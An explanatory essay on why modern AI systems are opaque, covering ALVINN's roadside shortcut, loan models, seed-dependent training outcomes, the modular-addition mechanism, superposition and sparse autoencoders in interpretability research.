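# Why modern AI systems are black boxes, and what that does to scientific study, recovery from attacks and human supervision

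## What "black box" means in AI

In artificial intelligence, a black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see, but not how it gets from one to the other. This condition is called opacity. Sometimes the owner keeps the system's workings secret, and sometimes anyone may inspect them but nobody can understand them. Opacity is most troublesome in systems whose behaviour comes from data instead of rules that a programmer wrote, which now include nearly all prominent AI.

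An early and unusually well documented case comes from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where a graduate student, Dean Pomerleau, was teaching a computer to drive. His system, ALVINN, took in camera pictures while a person steered and afterwards steered by itself. Most of the work used a converted Chevrolet van, and the highway runs used a ruggedized successor. In his doctoral thesis, Pomerleau (1992), in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, described a highway test that went wrong. After two miles of training the system drove alone for about four miles. Then it came to a bridge with concrete barriers along the edges, and the vehicle swerved so sharply that the safety driver had to step in. There was no faulty line of code to look for, because no line of code said how to steer. (Pomerleau told the story again in 2016 for Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black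 Box of AI?*, which sets it on city streets. The thesis, written at the time, is the better record.)

Finding the cause meant examining the network itself. A model is a calculation that turns an input into an output, and ALVINN's turned a picture of the road into a steering direction. It was a neural network, which calculates in layers. Each layer is a row of simple units that take numbers from the row before and pass numbers on. The first layer held a camera picture shrunk to 30 by 32 points, or 960 numbers. Next came four units, called "hidden" because they are neither input nor output, and then 30 output units, which stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right.

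Every connection between units has a weight, a number that multiplies whatever passes along it. The weights, together with a constant that each unit adds, are the model's parameters. In the lecture slides *ALVINN*, Waibel counts 3,994 of them. Parameters stay fixed while the finished model is in use. Activations are the numbers the units produce for a given picture, so they change with every new picture. During training, the computer sets the parameters by comparing the model's steering with the human driver's, adjusting the weights slightly to shrink the difference, and repeating this many times. Deep learning applies the same idea to networks with many more layers, and today's large language models have billions of parameters.

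Pomerleau drew the weights of each hidden unit as a grid of light and dark squares, laid out like the camera picture. Large weights appeared in the upper corners, where the camera saw the roadside. The left roadside had been grass along the whole training stretch. A big patch of grass in the corner meant the vehicle had drifted left and should turn right, so the size of the patch predicted the driver's steering very well, and the network had learned to depend on it. The bridge had no grass. Test pictures supported the diagnosis. On the 32 that showed a guardrail, the steering error was more than double the average for the full set of 180.

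The diagnosis mattered for the repair because a common remedy for training data that lack variety, adding random speckle to the pictures, made the steering worse. The speckle blotted out the thin lane markings but left the large grass patch visible. The successful repair altered or inserted whole objects, mostly near the upper corners, in three of every four presentations of a training picture, so that the roadside was no longer a reliable guide. The retrained network crossed the same bridge and drove 21.2 miles before a change in the road's width disrupted its steering.

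Pomerleau concluded that neural networks are "not just black boxes", but his chapter on interpreting them reports mixed results. One network, trained on a road with no left turns, handled left turns badly, and its weight diagram showed little sign of this. In another network, two of the four hidden units seemed only to work against the correct answer. To find out what they did, even in a network this small, Pomerleau had to present roads at many positions and angles, record each unit's activation, and multiply it by the unit's weight to a given steering direction. He found that the two units suppressed wrong directions. The method relied on a road's position and angle varying smoothly, and he expected suitable dimensions to be harder to find for speech or handwriting.

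### One loan decision, three models

Models other than neural networks can also be hard to follow. Take an invented loan applicant who earns $42,000 a year, spends 35% of it on debt payments, has held the same job for three years and missed one payment in the past two years. Suppose first that the bank scores applicants on a points system with a pass mark of 70.

| Fact | Applicant | Points earned | Most points available |
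|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income | $42,000 | 25 | 35 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 35% | 15 | 25 |
| Years in current job | 3 | 20 | 20 |
| Missed payments in two years | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | | 65 | 110 |

The bank refuses the loan, and a clerk can see why. With no missed payment, the total would have been 90, enough for approval. If debt payments under 30% of income earn the full 25 points, reducing them below 30% would also have been enough, with a total of 75.

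Now suppose that the bank uses an ensemble of 500 decision trees. A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions, chosen during training, in which each answer determines the next step. One tree might start with whether debt payments exceed 33% of income and, if they do, move on to missed payments. Another might start with time in the job and never reach missed payments. If each tree has six questions to answer before it votes, the decision rests on 3,000 answers and a count, say 265 to 235 against the applicant. Anyone with the file can print and check all the answers, but it is harder to explain to the applicant why the bank turned them down. The missed payment weighs heavily in some trees and not at all in others, and in many it matters only above a certain level of debt, which differs from tree to tree. The bank can experiment on the model by removing the missed payment and rerunning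 the vote to see whether the decision changes. The result is useful, but it holds only for this applicant.

A small neural network for the same job might have two hidden layers of 20 units and 541 parameters. Write income in hundreds of thousands of dollars (0.42), the debt share as 0.35, time in the job in decades (0.3) and missed payments as a count (1). The first hidden unit might then compute:

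0.9 × 0.42 − 1.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 = 0.168

Each hidden unit passes on a positive result unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so this one sends 0.168 to all 20 units of the next layer. After 500 multiplications the network's output is 0.46, below a cut-off of 0.5, and the bank refuses the loan. A person with a calculator could check the arithmetic in an afternoon. But the 0.168 combines all four facts, and no ordinary word describes the combination. The effect of each fact on the unit's output can also differ between applicants. With a second missed payment, the sum would be −0.032 and the unit would pass on zero, so an extra $1,000 of income would not change its output.

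A person can inspect every step in all three models, but can follow the steps from the facts to the refusal only in the points score. There, each fact adds the same points whatever the other facts are. In the ensemble and the network, the effect of one fact depends on the others, through more combinations than anyone can keep in mind. The number of combinations matters more than the type of model. A single short decision tree is easy to follow, but a points score with thousands of entries for combinations of facts would not be.

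Statisticians were arguing about black-box models well before deep learning took off. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), Leo Breiman, a pioneer of decision trees and ensembles of them, complained that statisticians relied almost entirely on models that assume in advance how the data arose. He wanted them to make more use of algorithmic models, which treat that process as unknown, partly for their accuracy.

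### Opaque to whom?

An applicant may also be unable to understand a model for reasons unrelated to its mathematics. In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) lists as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. If a bank keeps its points table confidential, secrecy makes even the simplest model opaque. If the bank publishes the table as computer code, an applicant who cannot program still can't understand it, though a friend who can program could explain it in minutes. If the model has 500 decision trees, publication and a friend's help are not enough, because even the bank's own analysts can't understand a model that large.

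A system can be a black box because it is secret, even if its workings are simple enough to understand. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is a black box because it is proprietary. Doboszewski and Elder, citing a 2019 paper by Cynthia Rudin, note that its documentation indicates the calculation is not too complex for people to follow.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys formally defined opacity, with computer simulations in mind, in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). On his definition, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps that bear on whether to believe the result. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Opacity therefore depends on the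 person and the time. Pomerleau's network was opaque to him on the day of the bridge and less so once he had drawn its weights. This fits San Pedro's view, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, that opacity comes in degrees. What counts as relevant can vary too, since one mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to mention.

The definition works well for a simulation with far too many steps for anyone to check, but less well for the small loan network. Someone who has gone through all 500 multiplications knows every step and still cannot say why the bank refused the loan. The definition covers this case only if the "relevant elements" include what the intermediate numbers stand for. Eric Winsberg's description of climate models, which Doboszewski and Elder quote, fits the network better. He wrote that those models are opaque to some degree because the people who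 build and use them do not always understand which features account for their successes and failures. On that account, a model can be opaque even when it is small enough to check by hand.

### Looking inside and understanding what is there

People often confuse the claim that we cannot look inside AI systems with the claim that we do not understand what we see there. At a university event in November 2026, the physicist Barak Shoshany asked his audience which groups fully understand how modern AI works. The answer on his slide was that nobody does and that AIs are black boxes. Henry (2026), a self-described armchair researcher who was in the audience, objected in a blog post, *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*. He pointed out that someone who only exchanges text with a commercial model cannot look inside it, but someone who has the weights can read its internal state layer by layer. In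 his view, models can be inspected, but the science of doing so is immature.

Henry is right about that, but his further conclusion that such a model is no black box is mostly a matter of wording. If nobody can explain the outputs from the internal numbers, people have not yet learned much more from those numbers than from the outputs. Henry also draws a comparison with biology, where researchers have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what it does and why. He takes this as a sign that incomplete understanding is normal in a young field. It supports a more pessimistic reading equally well, since about forty years with the full diagram have not been enough to settle how even a very small nervous system works.

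The two problems call for different remedies. When someone is withholding access, the remedy is disclosure, whether through a law, a court order, a contract or a company's decision to release its weights. A defendant scored by COMPAS needs disclosure, as do outside researchers studying closed commercial models. Better methods for reading networks would not help that defendant. When people have access but do not understand the system, disclosure achieves little. Publishing all 541 parameters of the loan network would not help the applicant. She needs either research into what the numbers do, of the kind Pomerleau carried out, or a bank that switches to a model people can follow. Such research is harder in large networks, perhaps partly because of superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more properties of their input than they have units by letting those properties overlap. It also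 requires access to the weights, so access still has to come first. But a regulator who demands "transparency" without specifying which kind may receive the weights with no explanation of what they do.

Understanding a trained network also involves two separate questions: why it gives a certain output for a certain input, and why training left its parameters with the values they have. Anders Søgaard distinguished them in a 2023 paper that Doboszewski and Elder summarize. Pomerleau had to answer both. His network swerved because its weights tied the steering to the roadside, and it had learned those weights from two miles of highway with grass along the left edge.

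## How training produces mechanisms that nobody wrote

Training adjusts a network's parameters using a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong an output is. A very simple loan model might have a single parameter, θ, and predict repayment by multiplying θ by the borrower's income in hundreds of thousands of dollars. An output of 1 means that the borrower will repay. If θ is 1, the model outputs 0.42 for a past borrower who earned $42,000. She repaid, so the right output was 1, and the squared-error loss is (0.42 − 1)² ≈ 0.336.

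The computer then works out the gradient of the loss, written ∇L(θ), which is the slope of the loss as θ changes. Here the slope is 2 × 0.42 × (0.42 − 1) = −0.487. It is negative, so raising θ will lower the loss. The rule for changing the parameter is:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate, η, is a small number that the designers pick. If it is 0.1, θ moves from 1 to 1.049, the prediction rises to 0.44 and the loss falls to 0.313. The computer then repeats this with another example. This procedure is called gradient descent. In the loan network with 541 parameters, the gradient is a list of 541 slopes, and each one depends on the current values of other parameters. In a large language model, the list has billions of entries. The examples are passages of text, and the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that came next.

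Designers choose the architecture (how many units there are and how they connect), the data and the loss. Training then produces the procedure that the finished model follows as a by-product of reducing the loss, without anyone choosing it. Pomerleau chose four hidden units and two miles of highway, and training produced a network that relied on the grass. The grass was a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data and fails elsewhere.

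Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that mathematics and code specify a network and its training entirely. He writes that theory still predicts little about what training will produce, and that the field advances mostly by experiment. An October 2026 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional repeats a popular comparison, that networks are "grown, like a plant, rather than constructed, like a bridge". The comparison is fair about the result but misleading about the process, because people have complete rules for training a network but not for growing a plant.

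### Knowing every step of training without understanding it

Stein and Raidl (2026) call this problem "learning opacity" in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. It is a lack of understanding of how a network's weights change during training and of the phenomena that appear along the way. The people who run the training have the algorithm, the data and, if they want it, a record of every weight, but they usually can't predict even roughly how a change to the set-up will alter the result.

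Stein and Raidl trace the difficulty to properties that training shares with complex systems in nature. One is sensitivity to the starting point. Before training, the computer fills the network with random weights, and the range it draws them from can decide the outcome. In one experiment they cite, a network learned its task under one setting but failed to learn at all when a single number in that setting changed. Another property is feedback. Each weight's update depends on the gradient, which depends on all the weights and so changes with every update. The causes therefore don't form a one-way chain that researchers could follow back. Training is also sensitive to the data and their order. They cite a 2017 experiment by Koh and Liang in which a deliberate change to one training image, too slight to see, flipped the model's answers on 16 of 30 test images.

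Stein and Raidl conclude from this that some opacity may be irreducible, since a learning method without these properties would be a different method. Their argument doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a process can be sensitive to its starting point and still have general features that people understand, as storms do. They partly concede this when they suggest that coarser descriptions of training might be a promising route. Their argument does explain why reading the training code, or even replaying the whole run, rarely shows why the model came out as it did.

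### Equal scores, different models

Stein and Raidl hold that the method for drawing the starting weights matters more than the exact values drawn. That is about right when a model is tested only on data resembling its training data, but on other data the exact values can matter a great deal.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, 50 times. They changed only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, including the starting weights and the order of the examples. On ordinary test photographs, the 50 models had almost the same accuracy, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then ran stress tests, which use inputs that differ from the training data in some chosen way. On coarsely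 pixelated photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. On brightened photographs, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so the seed mattered far more for some changes than for others.

The fall in average accuracy is a familiar effect of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is later used on. The wider spread is a separate problem, which D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Those models may rely on different cues, and the usual test doesn't reveal the difference. A network that steered by the grass and one that steered by the lane markings could have scored the same on Pomerleau's two miles of highway. D'Amour and colleagues found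 similar divergence in models that read eye photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data, in models that classify skin conditions, and in how strongly language models associate occupations with gender.

Later experiments found the effect in larger models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model containing a two-billion-parameter language model. They trained six versions on 460 hours of clean recorded speech, each with a different seed. On held-out speech from the same collection, the share of words the versions got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection, it varied by 8.57 points, and the version that had scored best on the first collection did worst. All six had started from identical weights, so the initial weights could not be the cause. Most of the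 spread remained when the researchers switched off dropout, a technique that randomly disables units during training, so the most likely source is the order of the examples. For Black speakers, the group for whom the model performed worst, error rates differed by 4.68 points between seeds. Training on more data, and on more varied data, reduced the seed's influence but did not remove it.

For *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times to reason in Greek, using a different random seed each time. Changing the seed affected accuracy more than any change they tried to the data or training recipe. The share of responses with no final answer in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%. But all three versions reasoned entirely in Greek, so training reliably set the language of the reasoning, while accuracy and answer format depended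 on the seed.

Some evidence suggests that larger models trained from different random seeds make more similar predictions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the word probabilities of language models during training. Models with different seeds first became more alike and then diverged, and only the larger ones slowly converged again. Models agreed sooner on common words than on rare ones. These results are compatible with the large differences between seeds in the Greek experiment, because average agreement can hide disagreement on unusual inputs.

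### A network that adds around a circle

Researchers have come closest to a full account of what training produced, and why, in networks that do clock arithmetic. Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. For example, 70 + 60 is 130, which is 17 past a full turn, so the answer is 17.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, on this task in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). It had one layer and, going by its dimensions, roughly 225,000 parameters. For each pair of numbers, it scored all 113 possible answers, and the one with the highest score was its answer. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. After about 1,400 passes through the training pairs, it had memorised them but still failed on the others. At around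 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking. The network now had a general method for adding, though its training had consisted only of sums and their answers.

The method turned out to be trigonometry. The network places each number on a circle, at an angle of w times the number, where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k, the frequency, is how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. For inputs a and b, the network's first stage supplies the sines and cosines of wa and wb. The middle of the network multiplies and combines them according to two school identities:

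cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The last stage scores each candidate answer c with a third identity:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, including zero. If c is the right answer, a+b−c is either 0 or 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the score is 1. Every wrong answer scores less, but with one frequency the margin can be tiny. For 70 + 60 and k = 14, the wrong answer 9 scores 0.998. The network widens the margin by adding the cosines for five frequencies, which all peak together only at the right answer.

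| Frequency k | Answer 17 (right) | Answer 16 | Answer 9 | Answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5.0 | −2.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

The totals here give the five frequencies equal weight, which the real network does only roughly. On that simplification, no wrong answer to any sum scores above 2.6. Answer 16, which a person might give by a slip, is one of the least likely errors for this mechanism. (The paper's appendix has −0.56 for the bottom-right cosine, but the formula gives −0.65.)

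A formula can fit a network's behaviour without being what the network computes, so Nanda and colleagues checked the formula against the network's internals. It accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores. Of the 512 units in the network's middle layer, 433 closely followed simple combinations of sines and cosines at one frequency. Replacing those units' activations with the combinations raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. In the most direct test, they deleted parts of the output. Removing any of the five frequencies seriously harmed performance, while removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%, because the rest had been slight noise.

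The researchers also removed the five frequencies from partly trained versions of the network. From about pass 1,400 onwards, this hurt performance on the training pairs more and more. The trigonometric mechanism was therefore growing for thousands of passes while accuracy on unseen pairs barely changed.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues had shown which quantities the middle layer produces, but not how its units produce them when they can only add up their inputs and replace negative results with zero. That layer was "still treated as a black-box". A description of an algorithm can be right and pass strong tests without explaining how each step is carried out.

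The mechanism also varies from one network to another. With four other seeds, Nanda and colleagues found the same trigonometric method, but with different frequencies, and only three or four of them. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found a different method in similar networks trained to add modulo 59. These networks also place the numbers on a circle, but they work out the sum from the direction of the midpoint between the two inputs, as seen from the centre. When the inputs lie almost opposite each other, the midpoint falls near the centre and its direction is a poor guide to the sum, so the networks use several circles. A network of this kind was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% with three. Small changes to the architecture or the starting weights can decide which method appears. Someone who has worked out one network therefore can't assume that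 another trained on the same task and data works the same way.

For a simpler version of the problem, mathematicians have explained part of why training produces the mechanism it does. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied networks with a single hidden layer, where each hidden unit's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. They proved, for a mathematically convenient type of unit, that the frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the unit's incoming and outgoing weights grows exponentially faster than the others, until it is the only one left. Stein and Raidl count sensitivity to the starting weights as a source of opacity, but here it is part of the explanation. The result has limits even within clock arithmetic. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026)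 describes a network with just one hidden unit that does not settle on a single frequency. He and colleagues also note that how networks learn features from natural data remains largely unclear.

The work on clock arithmetic proves that training can produce a precise mechanism that nobody designed, and that people can sometimes recover it from the weights. It is much weaker evidence that people could do the same for a large model. Nanda and colleagues had every possible input, the right answer for each, and a branch of mathematics that fitted what they saw. Even so, the analysis took "significant amounts of manual effort". No count of the hours exists, but in a blog post, *Interlude*, Nanda presents the work as his first published results after some months of independent research. He and his co-authors warned that larger models contain more and bigger mechanisms, and that the analysis would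 need automating.

It may now be possible to analyse large networks this way. According to Hyperdimensional, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire AI, argues that AI agents could do much of the work. But the agents would still need a way to tell what each part of a network represents. The parts of the adding network matched sines and cosines, which mathematicians already knew how to recognise. For most of what a language model does, researchers have no such formula to look for.

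## How networks store concepts, and why they are hard to read

The simplest way for a network to store a concept would be to give it its own unit, called a neuron, that is active only when the concept is present. Anyone with a list of labelled neurons could then read off which concepts the network had detected in a picture. A network can also use distributed representation, in which each concept is a pattern across many neurons and each neuron is part of many patterns.

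*Zoom In*, a 2020 paper by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, describes features as directions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. The activations of three neurons, for example, are three numbers that define a point in space. If a cat in the input moves that point in the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), that direction is the network's cat feature. This description covers concepts spread across several neurons as well as concepts with their own neuron, whose directions run along a single axis.

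The best-known neuron that seemed hard to label comes from the same paper. It is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014, and it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A neuron like this, which responds to several things that look unrelated to a human observer, is called polysemantic. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Dreyer and colleagues found others in ResNet-50, including one that responds to lipstick and wild boars and another that responds to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. The first neuron's activation alone does not show whether a picture contains a boar, and switching the neuron off to stop the network recognising boars may also damage its handling of lipstick.

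*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* attributes polysemantic neurons to simple linear algebra, since the same point can have many sets of coordinates and the network's coordinates need not match ours. This slightly overstates how arbitrary the network's coordinates are. Each neuron applies its own cut-off to its own number (in the loan network, it replaced negatives with zero), so rotating the axes would change what the network computes. The explanation also doesn't settle whether a network can hold more concepts than it has neurons.

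### Fitting five features into two numbers

The superposition hypothesis is that networks do this by letting features overlap. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues studied the idea in a toy model small enough to draw. Its input, x, is a list of numbers, one for each feature, and most of them are zero. A table of weights, W, squeezes x into a shorter list, Wx. The same weights turned on their side, Wᵀ, expand it again. The model then adds a constant to each number (the list b) and replaces negative results with zero, an operation written ReLU:

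x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts W and b to make the output, x̂, as close as possible to x. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. WᵀW holds the overlaps between these directions, and for directions of length 1 the overlap is the cosine of the angle between them. Perpendicular directions have no overlap, so they don't interfere. But a list of two numbers allows only two perpendicular directions, so any further feature must interfere with the readings of others.

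Suppose there are five features. The most even arrangement is a pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72° apart. Neighbours overlap by cos 72° = 0.31, and the rest by cos 144° = −0.81. If only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, the five readings start out as 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU removes the negative ones. A constant of −0.31 removes the other two false readings, but it also cuts the true one to 0.69. Making every direction 20% longer and the constant −0.45 restores the true reading to 1. The two numbers can now report any one of five features perfectly, as long as it is fully present and alone. Combinations cause trouble:

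| Features present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, both features that are present disappear and one that is absent appears instead. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an everyday example of this: a network that activates "dog" and "heart" together may treat the result as "apple".

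How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. If each of the five is independently present in 1% of inputs, two or more coincide in only 0.1% of inputs, whereas keeping two features and ignoring the other three would miss something in 3%. But if each feature is present half the time, two or more coincide in 81% of inputs. Training the toy model therefore produces the pentagon when features are sparse, meaning usually absent, but keeps only the two most important features when they are usually present. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes superposition as a way to store the most information when features are sparse.

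The problem looks worse in two dimensions than it is in a real network. Suppose we pick directions at random in d dimensions by setting every coordinate to either 1/√d or −1/√d. The overlap between two of them is then the average of d coin flips, each worth 1 or −1, so it is usually close to zero. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its size exceeds some small ε is at most 2e^(−ε²d/2). N directions form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds ε is less than N²e^(−ε²d/2). If N is no larger than e^(ε²d/4), that chance is below 1, so a set of N nearly perpendicular directions must exist.

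The number of nearly perpendicular directions therefore grows exponentially with the dimension. If directions can overlap by up to 0.2 (angles of at least 78°), a space of 1,000 dimensions has room for at least 22,000 of them, and a space of 2,000 dimensions has room for at least 485 million. The number of exactly perpendicular directions only doubles, from 1,000 to 2,000. Sparsity is still necessary because the small overlaps add up when many features are active. In 1,000 dimensions, ten active features with random directions typically produce a false reading of about 0.1, but a thousand active features would produce a false reading of about 1, as large as a true one.

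This geometry shows that superposition could be useful to a network, but not that networks use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still classes it as a hypothesis for large language models, because polysemantic neurons can have other causes. In the clearest demonstration, which is artificial, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (*Sparse Transformer*, 2026) built a small language model in which each layer has 8,192 neurons but only a few may fire at a time. Most of these neurons were easy to label. When the researchers trained a layer of 1,024 ordinary neurons to imitate one of these layers, the features ended up in superposition. So compression can cause superposition, at least when researchers impose the compression.

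### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap, a researcher needs to recover their directions before reading them. Since 2023, the usual tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the first one's activations.

The researcher runs the model on a large amount of text and records the activations at one layer, perhaps 1,000 numbers for each word. Call that list x. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, turns it into a much longer list f, perhaps 16,000 numbers, and the second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from f:

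f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Training reduces the loss |x − x̂|² + λΣfᵢ. The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalizes having many active entries in f or strong ones, and the researcher chooses λ to set its weight. Each column of W_d is a candidate feature direction, and the full set is called a dictionary. A person or another AI model then reads the passages that most activate each entry of f and labels the entry. Researchers can check the label by turning the entry up or down in the original model and seeing how the output changes.

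The pentagon shows why the second term helps. The point for feature 1 alone is (1, 0), but features 2 and 5, each at a strength of 1.62, add up to the same point. Both descriptions rebuild it perfectly, but the second term is 1 for feature 1 alone and 3.24 for the pair, so training favours the correct description. When features 1 and 3 are both present, however, their sum is the same point as feature 2 at 0.62, and the term is smaller for the wrong description. An autoencoder can therefore be trusted only where few features are active at once, and whether that is true of a network is one of the things researchers want to find out.

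The first results looked very good. In 2023 Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* applied the method to a tiny language model with 512 neurons and found a feature that seemed to stand for God. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (September 2026) describes two problems that emerged later. A feature labelled "God" might respond to anything vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, and sometimes to text with no evident connection. Different teams that mapped the same model also reported different features, which suggests that a dictionary does not simply list the network's own parts. A dictionary scores well on the loss if it rebuilds the activations accurately from a few features at a time, and many different dictionaries may do that.

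Another result casts doubt on the usual ways of scoring dictionaries. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, and still obtained features that looked interpretable. This may be because the text already has structure and a random network preserves most of it. Some features of trained models clearly do come from learned computation, but common overall scores often don't distinguish these from the rest.

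The dictionary also fails to rebuild part of the activations. Bushnaq (2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*) estimated how much this harms a model by replacing its activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction. With the best autoencoders of the time, the model usually predicted text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He argued that papers made the damage look small by reporting the change in loss on an ordinary scale, when a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that this seemed true, though the conversion into computing power is hard to do well. The missing part may also contain something important. Hyperdimensional quotes Olah as saying that a large part of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

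The training objective may be part of the problem. An autoencoder learns to copy activations, whereas an interpretability researcher wants to know how the model computes them. A transcoder, a related tool, learns to turn a layer's input into its output. Korznikov and colleagues compared the two tools fairly by using the neurons of their sparse model as a reference answer. The transcoder's directions matched those neurons much better, with a cosine similarity 52.6% higher than the autoencoder's.

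According to Astral Codex Ten, the dictionaries generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection. The simplest of these methods is a linear probe. A researcher averages the activations from labelled examples of whatever they want to detect, which gives a direction, and then measures how far new activations point in that direction.

In 2025 a Google DeepMind team announced that it was moving effort away from research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Lewis Smith, Nanda and colleagues explained the decision in a progress update, *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research*, which *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) cites. The team had done a good deal to develop the method, so its decision counts for more than an outsider's criticism would.

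### The case that networks are "already clean"

Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on October 15, 2026, that the field had been solving the wrong problem. The essay's working hypothesis is that most neurons can be understood as they are, without a second network to untangle them.

He begins with the cat-and-car neuron. When he looked again at pictures he had seen hundreds of times and asked what single thing they might have in common, he saw a V shape. Cat faces have it, as do the fronts of cars seen at an angle. Pool-table corners and the pointed fronts of bullet trains also activate the neuron, while round shapes suppress it. According to the essay, InceptionV1 has more than a hundred such neurons, each detecting a pose that different objects share.

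Finding a meaning that fits all of a neuron's known examples is weak evidence, because a clever person, or an AI agent with enough time, can find a link between almost any set of objects. Hyperdimensional illustrates this with an invented neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, all of which are made in Italy. A proposed meaning is more credible when it predicts cases other than the ones it was based on. The pool table and the round shapes are this kind of evidence, although successes chosen afterwards are weaker evidence than a prediction written down first.

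*Zoom In* also presented a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. It interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing the car feature where later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He knows of no other published circuit in which later neurons read out a feature stored this way.

His retraining experiments are more persuasive. Almost no neuron in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 was easy to interpret. He retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories. One might respond to many kinds of car, where a larger network had separate neurons for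 specific cars. This favours his theory over the rival one, which holds that networks combine unrelated things when they lack the capacity to store them separately, and so predicts that the smallest versions would do this most. Still, InceptionV1 is an image classifier, whose last layer sits close to an output made of human categories, and a language model has to keep track of far more.

For language models, Cammarata relies on a pattern he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron first detects one thing during training and then comes to detect related things. One neuron at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think it responded to unrelated things. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, describes another neuron that fired on "pr", but also on apparently random strings in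 web addresses and on some Bengali. The strings decoded to "pr" words, and the Bengali also fitted once translated.

Cammarata lists five possible reasons for a neuron to look polysemantic: superposition, recursive generalization, poor tools, poor explanations and poor learning by the network. He argues that if superposition is rare, researchers can start studying neurons straight away, and each one they understand should make its neighbours easier to work out. He also suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls that idea highly speculative.

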